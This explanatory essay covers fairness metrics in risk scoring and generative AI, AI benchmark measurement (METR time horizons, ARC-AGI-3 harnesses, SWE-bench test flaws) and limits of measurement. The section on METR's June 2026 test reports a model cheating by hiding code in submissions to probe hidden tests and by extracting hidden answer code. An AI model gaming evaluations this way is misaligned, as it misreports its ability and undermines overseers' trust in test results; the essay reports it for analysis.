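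Both of these measures use *Y*, so they are only as accurate as the record of who reoffended. In the COMPAS data, *Y* records a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily, *Y* will overstate that group's offending relative to the other's. Equal selection rates avoid this problem because they don't use *Y*, but for the same reason they don't reflect who reoffends.

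### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a system with equal predictive value generally cannot have equal error rates if one group reoffends more than the other. The proof needs four quantities for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
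- FPR is the false-positive rate.
- FNR is the false-negative rate.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the system correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The number of false flags is therefore *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

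FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the right-hand side generally differs between the groups, and so must the false-positive rate. Suppose the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and both groups have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
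| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 60 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

In both groups, the system's flags are right 70% of the time and it misses 30% of reoffenders. But among people who won't reoffend, it is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

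Equalizing the false-positive rates creates another inequality. If the system flagged 30% of the non-reoffenders in group B, as it does in group A, it would make 240 false flags in group B alongside 140 correct ones. A flag would then be right 37% of the time in group B and 70% of the time in group A. If the system instead lowered group A's false-positive rate to 7.5% while keeping its flags 70% accurate, it would have to miss 82.5% of the reoffenders in group A.

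Equal selection rates conflict with both of the other measures. Suppose the system flags 350 people in each group. For 70% of those flagged in group B to reoffend, the group would need at least 245 reoffenders, but it has only 200. A useful system also cannot have both equal selection rates and equal error rates. If it flags reoffenders more often than other people, and flags each at the same rate in both groups, it will flag more people in the group with more reoffenders.

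The required gap between error rates depends on the base rates. Chouldechova used records of 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With equal PPV and FNR, the formula gives black defendants a false-positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. Chouldechova still found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica's cut-off for high risk was too low.

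### A parallel result, and the exceptions

Many systems report a probability instead of a yes/no flag. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for these systems, using three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, meaning that 30% of the people in a group who score 0.3, for example, should reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

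Some short algebra shows why these conditions clash. Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, or *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. This gives 1 − *y* = *x* for a group with a base rate of 50% and 1 − *y* = 4*x* for a group with a base rate of 20%. Since *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, both equations hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so every future reoffender must score 1 and everyone else must score 0.

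Kleinberg and colleagues identify two cases in which a system can meet all three fairness conditions. The first is perfect prediction, where the available data show for certain who will reoffend. The second is equal base rates. If 30% of each group reoffends, a system can meet the conditions by giving everybody a score of 0.3, although that score wouldn't help anyone tell people apart. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges, since it doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

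Chouldechova's statement of her result omits one more exception for yes/no flags. If PPV is 1 in both groups, her formula makes the false-positive rate 0 in both, whatever the base rates. A system that flagged 70% of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else would have equal predictive value and equal error rates, even though it missed 30% of reoffenders. It would not be calibrated, however, because the absence of a flag would imply a different risk in each group. In the example, 23% of the unflagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with 7% in group B.

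None of this helps equalize selection rates when base rates differ. Even a perfect system would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, because those are their base rates.

The theorems rule out certain combinations of measures, but fairness is still a meaningful idea, and one measure may still suit a given case. Suppose two colleagues work 20 and 40 hours a week. Their employer cannot give them equal hourly pay and equal weekly pay unless she pays them nothing. Fair pay still means something, and the choice between the two rules isn't arbitrary, but someone has to argue for one of them. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to choose among fairness measures.

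### Choosing a measure by context

One approach is to choose a measure separately for each kind of decision. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may require them, but hard to justify when predicting crime. For risk scores, she works out what unequal errors would do to people under a given policy. Suppose a court sentences flagged defendants to three years and everyone else to one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between groups A and B is the difference between the two sentences times the gap in false-positive rates:

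(3 − 1) × (0.30 − 0.075) = 0.45 years

Members of group A who would never reoffend therefore spend over five months longer in prison on average. But if officials used the flag to offer extra support, the same gap would give group A more help, so the error rates alone don't show which group is worse off.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, consider both what caused the difference between groups and how a decision affects people. In one of their examples, a company invites job applicants to interviews, and all the applicants are qualified enough to benefit. Suppose two groups have equal innate potential, and one looks weaker on paper only because its members had worse schools. Equal selection rates may then be a defensible measure of fairness. They would be a bad measure for a preventive treatment with severe side effects, because the treatment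 benefits only people who would otherwise get the disease. If two groups have the same base rate but a model is less accurate for one of them, comparing error rates will reveal the problem.

Context helps rule out measures, but it may leave more than one. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides discussed the same scores and the same defendants, and neither relied on equal selection rates, yet they still disagreed. As Weerts and colleagues acknowledge, no one can tell from the data alone what caused a gap between groups, so people who agree on every recorded figure may choose different measures because they have different beliefs about schools or policing.

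### Deriving a measure from a moral theory

Another approach is to begin with a moral principle and work out what it requires someone to measure. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, use a principle called fair equality of chances. It holds that people who are equally deserving should have equal prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their morally irrelevant characteristics. "Deserving" has a thin meaning here and covers anything that justifies different treatment, such as need, rights or merit. In symbols, for every level of deservingness *d* and any two sets of irrelevant characteristics *s* and *s*′:

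*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

In this formula, *b* is the amount of benefit or harm, and *F* is its distribution, or how likely each amount is. To apply the principle, somebody has to specify the benefit or harm, the morally decisive factors that make up *d*, and the morally arbitrary factors that make up *s*.

Some of the earlier measures are special cases of the principle, in which the harm is a high-risk flag and the arbitrary factor is a person's group. If nothing justifies treating people differently, the principle requires equal selection rates. If the only justification is whether a person will in fact reoffend, it requires equal error rates. Equal predictive value does not follow as directly, because it compares what flagged people later do, not how the system treats people who are alike. Applying the principle makes explicit the moral assumption behind each measure,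 which is not stated in its formula.

Generative AI makes those assumptions harder to spot, since a story or a picture isn't a yes/no decision and people can disagree about whether it harms anyone. Truong and colleagues examine three published measures of stereotyping in language models. One counts the words that set a marginalised group apart from a dominant one, such as words about skin in a model's description of a Black woman. Another has the model complete sentences that differ only in a detail, such as whether a friend is a baker or an accountant, and compares how positive the completions are. The third scores the emotions in the model's vocabulary using a list rated by psychologists.

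All three supposedly measure the same kind of harm, but their results are on different scales, and none has a threshold for how much difference is too much. They also assume that nothing justifies a difference between groups, which is questionable for occupations. If a model writes a gloomier story about a janitor's day than about an office worker's, it may be reflecting lower pay and longer hours. Treating that difference as unfair would then penalise the model for accuracy. If pay and hours explain the difference, a better test would compare stories about jobs with similar conditions.

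Truong and colleagues do not claim to settle which factors are decisive. Gallie's two descriptions of social justice could both fit the formula, with merit as the decisive factor in one and need in the other, so people who agree on the principle could still demand opposite results. The factors can also overlap. A company might think it fair that paying subscribers get a better chatbot, even though this tends to exclude poorer users, whose poverty is arguably a morally arbitrary factor. The approach is useful because it requires people to state these choices openly, so that others can object to them. Its critique of the three measures is conceptual, and only trials with affected users could establish whether tests built this way would detect real harm better.

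### Whether any formula captures fairness

Some critics doubt that a better formula would be enough. Jacobs and Wallach argue that measures of equality between groups necessarily leave out parts of what philosophers and lawyers mean by fairness, because these measures cover only what happens inside one system. They mention four accounts of equal opportunity, and such formulas might capture one or two at most. Many accounts of fairness also involve justice, including just procedures and remedies for past wrongs. Suppose a court uses a system with equal error rates across groups but refuses to let defendants see or correct their files. Many people would call this unfair, yet giving defendants that right would not necessarily change the error rates.

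Averages can also conceal unfairness to individuals. In the earlier example, the system wrongly flags 60 people in group B. If a clerk swapped them for 60 other non-reoffenders in the same group whom he disliked, every rate in the table would stay the same. Computer scientists have proposed a separate standard, individual fairness, which says that similar people should be treated similarly. But this requires a measure of how similar two people are, and Jacobs and Wallach regard similarity as essentially contested too. Two defendants with the same criminal record may seem alike to a prosecutor but very different to a social worker who knows that one has just found a job.

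These arguments count heavily against calling a system fair because it passes a test, but they are a weaker reason to stop testing. ProPublica's comparison of error rates did not define fairness, but it showed that mistakes fell unequally on black and white defendants, which nobody could have learned from a single case. Similarly, a doctor can treat a high temperature as a reason to look for an illness without believing that a normal temperature means the patient is healthy.

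### When a measure becomes a constraint

A fairness metric describes a system as it is, while a fairness constraint is a condition that developers impose on it. To use a metric, somebody calculates the error rates for each group and looks at the gap. To use a constraint, developers instruct an algorithm to find the most accurate predictions it can while keeping the gap below a limit. Weerts and colleagues argue that a metric can be justified in a case where the matching constraint is not. (Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

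A method published in 2016 by Moritz Hardt and colleagues leaves a finished model unchanged and adjusts the cut-offs at which scores become decisions. Each group can have its own cut-off. If that doesn't equalise the groups' error rates, the method makes random decisions for people whose scores fall between two cut-offs.

Suppose a model predicts who will get a deadly disease, from health indicators that are more informative for women than for men. To put invented figures on it, the model detects 90% of the women who will get the disease and 70% of the men, and it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people of either sex. Moving the cut-off can't make the indicators more informative for men, so the only way for the method to equalise the error rates is to make the predictions for women worse. One way to do this is to ignore the model for a random quarter of women and flag one in ten of them by lottery.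 The false-positive rate for women stays at 10%, while their detection rate becomes:

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

The gap has disappeared, but of every 1,000 women who will get the disease, 200 more now go without treatment, and no man is any better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Developers might instead find better indicators for men, which would close the gap by saving lives. Both solutions would score the same on a metric that measures only the gap.

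The objection has less force when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a company rejects a strong applicant from one group, someone from another group can have the interview, so equalising may help the group that was worse off. Weerts and colleagues think past injustice could sometimes justify this. But if the decisions were random, two applicants with identical records might still get different answers, and neither could learn why.

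A fairness constraint can also fail to fix the injustice behind a disparity. In another of their cases, one group has a higher risk of disease because its members live where affordable, nutritious food is scarce. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in this group will get the disease, compared with 100 of every 1,000 in a better-fed group, and a model identifies them all correctly. Equal selection rates might require doctors to treat 200 people in each group. This would not make nutritious food any easier to get, and it would leave 100 people in the poorly fed group without the treatment they need while exposing 100 healthy people in the other group to side effects.

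These are stylised cases, as Weerts and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't establish how often real constraints do harm. Fairness can also require adjusting cut-offs. If biased managers mark every woman down by half a point in staff appraisals, lowering the cut-off for women by half a point exactly reverses the bias. An algorithm that enforces equal selection rates, however, moves the cut-offs until the same share of men and women pass, without measuring the bias. This gives the right correction only if equal shares would have passed under unbiased marking.

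## Performance and quality scores

Performance seems easier to measure than fairness because people who disagree about justice can often agree on whether a program runs or a player has won a game. Developers therefore test AI models on such tasks and report how often the models succeed. But someone still has to choose the tasks, the test conditions and the rule for what counts as success. The goal of knowing how good a model is does not determine these choices, and in several cases from 2026 a different choice gave the same model a very different score.

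### How a time horizon is calculated

A percentage on a benchmark means little by itself, because 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tries to avoid this problem by reporting results in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

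METR begins by timing people. It pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Next, an AI agent attempts the same task several times. (An agent is a model connected to tools and to a program that lets it work in many steps.) A scoring program marks the attempts, and METR converts each mark into success or failure. It then fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

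P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is 0 and the probability of success is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

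Kwa and colleagues also calculated an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the factor is five, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task. It has a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower than 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

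How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's testers were skilled but new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor ten hours would take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours. The contractors' times predicted the AI agents' results fairly well, but predictions based on the maintainers' times were too optimistic. A manager who takes "ten hours" to mean ten hours of her most experienced engineer's work will therefore expect too much of the agents.

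### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

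| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The figures are so far apart partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a capable model. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond the data, and rescoring a few attempts can move that point by weeks. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The lengths of the 31 long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest.

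The scoring rule also affects how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, Sol's score would be more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6. Even the "about level" comparison is imprecise, because METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

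An employer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, because a copied answer does not give her a program that works on new cases. A security researcher testing whether the model can find and exploit hidden flaws could reasonably count the same attempt as a success. Discarding the attempts is harder to defend, because it treats cheating as unrelated to difficulty, when a model may well cheat most on the tasks it cannot otherwise do. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

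METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. It also warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result would depend on the test even with a fixed scoring rule.

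### The choice of tasks

METR's estimates can change when the model and the scoring rule stay the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or rewrote some that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR had also switched to different testing software, but attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR thought the new set was better, but acknowledged that it was now estimating a slightly different quantity.

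Testing agents on tasks from people's jobs can also give different results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In October, the agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If success falls steadily with task length, the 50% horizon on this work is under four hours, compared with METR's lowest figure of 11.3 hours for Sol. The two organisations may have tested different models and estimated human time differently, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole gap.

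OpenAI also found large differences between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and one team's average is a poor guide for a team with a very different mix. If a team's work is 80% monitoring and 20% writing this kind of code, its expected success rate is 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 68%. With the proportions reversed, it is about 36%.

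### Two sets of test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple but unfamiliar video games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score measures how efficiently they complete the games, by comparing the number of actions they take with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Both can be right, since people may complete a game but score lower because of wasted moves.

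To play a game, a language model needs software, called a harness, that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for the same model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The results below are for three of the six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

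| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both settings are at maximum. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observed that Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

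OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why the harness matters so much, using attempts by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommended comparing models using the settings that customers get. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation for the difference.

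ARC Prize now publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future AI with human-level general ability. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The second score is more useful to a customer who plans to use those features. A researcher comparing models from several companies has reason to prefer the first, although the same interface may suit some models better than others.

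Mixing the two kinds of score is harder to justify. According to TNW, many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but people who compared 99.9% with 7.8% credited the newer model with gains that came from the harness.

### When a test rejects correct work

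Automatic tests can also give the wrong result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains real problems from large open-source software projects. A model changes the project's code to fix a problem, and a program then runs tests on the result. Suppose the task is to show an error message when someone enters a negative age, but the task description doesn't specify the wording. If the model's code displays "Age cannot be negative" and the test accepts only "Invalid age", the model fails despite having completed the task as described.

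In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the full set, to see whether the tests were at fault. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Another OpenAI audit that year also found tests that reject correct code in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI chose to examine problems that models tended to get wrong, so the 59.4% does not apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. Still, it represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the faulty tests rejected every solution that didn't match their hidden requirements, a model could write correct code for every problem and score only 84%. A higher score might then reflect lucky guesses about those requirements, or memorization. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that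 the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

Tests can also err in the other direction by passing work that nobody would want to use. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically. Code may pass every test and still be so badly organised that the next programmer has to rewrite it. A team that wants to count only usable code therefore has to have people review it or trust another language model to do so, and reviewers can disagree. Lee makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where people may disagree about whether someone did a task well even after it is finished.

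METR has started to include more work of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. Leaving such work out of a benchmark because it is hard to score would make AI look more capable than it is.

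### What "productivity" counts

Most people care about these scores because they want to know what AI will help them get done, and measures of that also depend on what one counts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases (finished versions made available to users) by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). We can't tell from these two percentages alone whether releases have become larger, developers are spending time correcting code written by AI, or more projects never reach users.

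Part of the gap could arise because writing code is only one stage of the work. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for writing code and six for planning, review and testing. If AI makes coding four times as fast, coding takes one day and the whole project takes seven, so the team completes only about 43% more projects in the same time.

Coding activity is a poor measure of output because customers cannot use a change to the code until somebody releases it. Releases are a better measure for customers and for firms that sell software, but they are only a proxy for value, since a small correction counts as much as a major new product. Downloads did not rise in line with releases, so the public may have gained less than the 30% rise in releases suggests. Coding activity is more useful to a manager who has to find people to review the code, because 180% more activity could create much more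 work for reviewers. Productivity usually means output per unit of input, such as per hour worked, so if developers worked longer hours to produce the additional releases, their productivity per hour rose by less than 30%.

A similar gap appeared at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

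According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort, and because faster individuals do not necessarily make a whole company faster. The 1.9 figure is more relevant to someone worried about the pace of AI development, but it is also uncertain because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can check METR's conclusions only to a limited extent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

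### When a narrow benchmark is still useful

Many benchmarks do not make clear what they are supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that more than half of them relied on a contested definition or gave none, and that slightly fewer than half offered neither an argument nor evidence that they measured the intended construct. A contested definition is a much smaller fault than a missing one, but Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless" or misleading.

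A benchmark can help rank models or track change without capturing everything people mean by reasoning or coding ability. If one model solves more of a fixed set of problems than another, that difference is real whatever the benchmark is called. But the ranking helps someone choose a model only if it would be the same on the work they need done. This is more likely if tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success on the same tasks. This suggests considerable overlap but leaves room for exceptions, and almost all the tasks involved software.

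A ranking also needs equal test conditions and a gap larger than the measurement error. Astra's lead over Sol on the Standard harness, 62.7% to 7.8%, is large enough to be convincing for those games. Sol's 11.3 hours against 12 for Opus 4.6 is almost no evidence of which is better. If one model is better at monitoring training runs and another is better at writing code, their overall order depends on how much weight each skill gets. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) draws on a theory of measurement under which numbers can represent capability only if the relation "at least as capable as" has certain properties. One is transitivity, which means that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

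Tracking change can work even when individual scores are inaccurate, if the errors stay constant. Suppose METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be. A model with a true horizon of one hour will appear to have a horizon of two, and a later model with a true horizon of four hours will appear to have eight. Both horizons are wrong, but the increase is still fourfold, or two doublings. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, than in any single model's horizon.

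*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, supports this. It varied the assumptions about human times, including how to treat people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. That would make its times for those tasks too short compared with its times for easy ones, and progress would look slower than it was.

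Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. When METR introduced its larger task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two trends do not cover exactly the same models because METR re-estimated only some of them, but METR thought the new tasks probably had a somewhat different spread of difficulty.

Even a reliable doubling time does not show that capability is growing at a steady rate, because time, like salary, has a ratio scale and capability may not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead, which predicted results on held-out data better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult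 for the systems than a 2-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

A benchmark also stops being useful for either purpose once models can solve nearly all of it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at all six effort settings. If more reasoning makes Astra better at unfamiliar problems, these games are too easy to measure the improvement.

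## Limits of cost and limits of observation

Only some of the things people call "hard to measure" could be measured with more funding. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, but it could pay more people to attempt the rest. A hospital that sends a patient home can never find out how she would have fared in intensive care, however much it spends.

A team can sort such cases by asking whether an unlimited budget for more of the same data would produce the missing value. If it would, the team faces a resource limit, which more money, time, data or access would remove. If it would not, the team may be collecting the wrong records, which is still a resource limit. For example, payslips will not show whether an employee leaves a mess for colleagues to clear up, however many the team collects, but asking the colleagues might. In other cases the value is definite but nobody can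 observe it, which is a limit of observation. There may also be no single definite value to find, which is an ontological limit, from the philosophical term for questions about what exists. These three names are not established terms, and one project can run into all three limits.

### Limits that money or time would remove

Many labels are scarce because each one takes skilled or laborious work to produce. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, gives the example of satellite images. Nobody can tell from a low-resolution image which crop is growing in a field, or from the lights at night how much a household consumes. Surveyors have to collect this information on the ground, which is expensive and may be impossible for years in a region at war.

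Small samples are a similar problem. As with repeated readings from a ruler, random errors matter less as records accumulate, so a hospital can make its estimates more precise by paying for more records, as far as its budget allows.

Some labels take a long time to arrive. A university that defines a good applicant as someone who will have a rewarding career has to wait decades to label this year's applicants. Money can't shorten the wait, though records of former students may help if those students resembled today's applicants. In other cases the data exist but belong to someone else, as with the car dealers' loan decisions in the study by Passi and Barocas.

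### What changes when AI makes measuring cheap

AI has greatly reduced the cost of some of this work. Economists have measured uncertainty about economic policy by the share of newspaper articles that discuss it. This once required training people to read and score articles, but a language model can now label a whole archive cheaply. Dell and Rambachan argue that the main difficulty is therefore shifting from finding any affordable measure to choosing among many plausible ones.

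Even with a careful written definition, a researcher must still choose the model, its settings and the wording of the prompt. Dell and Rambachan cite studies in which these choices changed the size of an estimate and even whether it was positive or negative. Baumann and colleagues repeated the labelling tasks from 21 published studies and found that a handful of rewordings of the prompt could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance). A researcher could therefore try prompts until one gave the result she wanted, perhaps without realising it.

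Checking that several models agree is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Developers train leading models on overlapping text and similar methods, so the models tend to make the same mistakes. If five models all treat any mention of the central bank as a sign of policy uncertainty, they will agree and still be wrong by the researcher's definition.

A better method is to have experts label a small random sample and use it to correct the model's results:

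corrected share = model's share over all articles + (experts' share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 100,000 articles and marks 30% of them as discussing policy uncertainty. Experts read a random 400 and mark 96, or 24%. The model had marked 128 of the same articles, or 32%, so it overstates the share by about 8 points. Subtracting this from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

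The correction works even if the model is badly biased, but a more accurate model gives a more precise estimate. If the model's labels differed from the experts' on 48 of the 400 articles, the corrected estimate would have a typical error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the experts' labels alone. If they differed on only 12, the typical error would fall below one point. Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred good labels are often enough for a yes/no question if the model is reasonably accurate.

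The sample has to represent the whole archive. If the experts read only articles that contain the word "uncertainty", they learn little about the model's mistakes on the others. The method also can't correct errors in the experts' labels. It corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which of the 99,600 unread articles are mislabeled. A developer who trains a system on those labels therefore also trains it on the mistakes.

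Sometimes nobody can collect a random sample from the place of interest, and researchers have to borrow evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a program looks for signs of crop burning in satellite images. In a region where surveyors have checked, farmers burned half the fields, and the program flags 80% of the burned fields and 10% of the others. In a second region, which surveyors can't reach, it flags 31% of all fields. If its error rates are the same there, the share of burned fields *x* must satisfy

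0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.31

which gives 30%. But a researcher could assume instead that a flag means the same thing in both regions. In the first region, 89% of flagged fields and 18% of unflagged fields had burned. Applying those percentages to the second region gives 0.31 × 89% + 0.69 × 18%, or about 40%. According to Dell and Rambachan, constant error rates may be plausible when the event physically produces the signal, as burning produces smoke. A visit to a random sample of fields would settle the matter, so this is a resource limit even if no one can afford to remove it yet.

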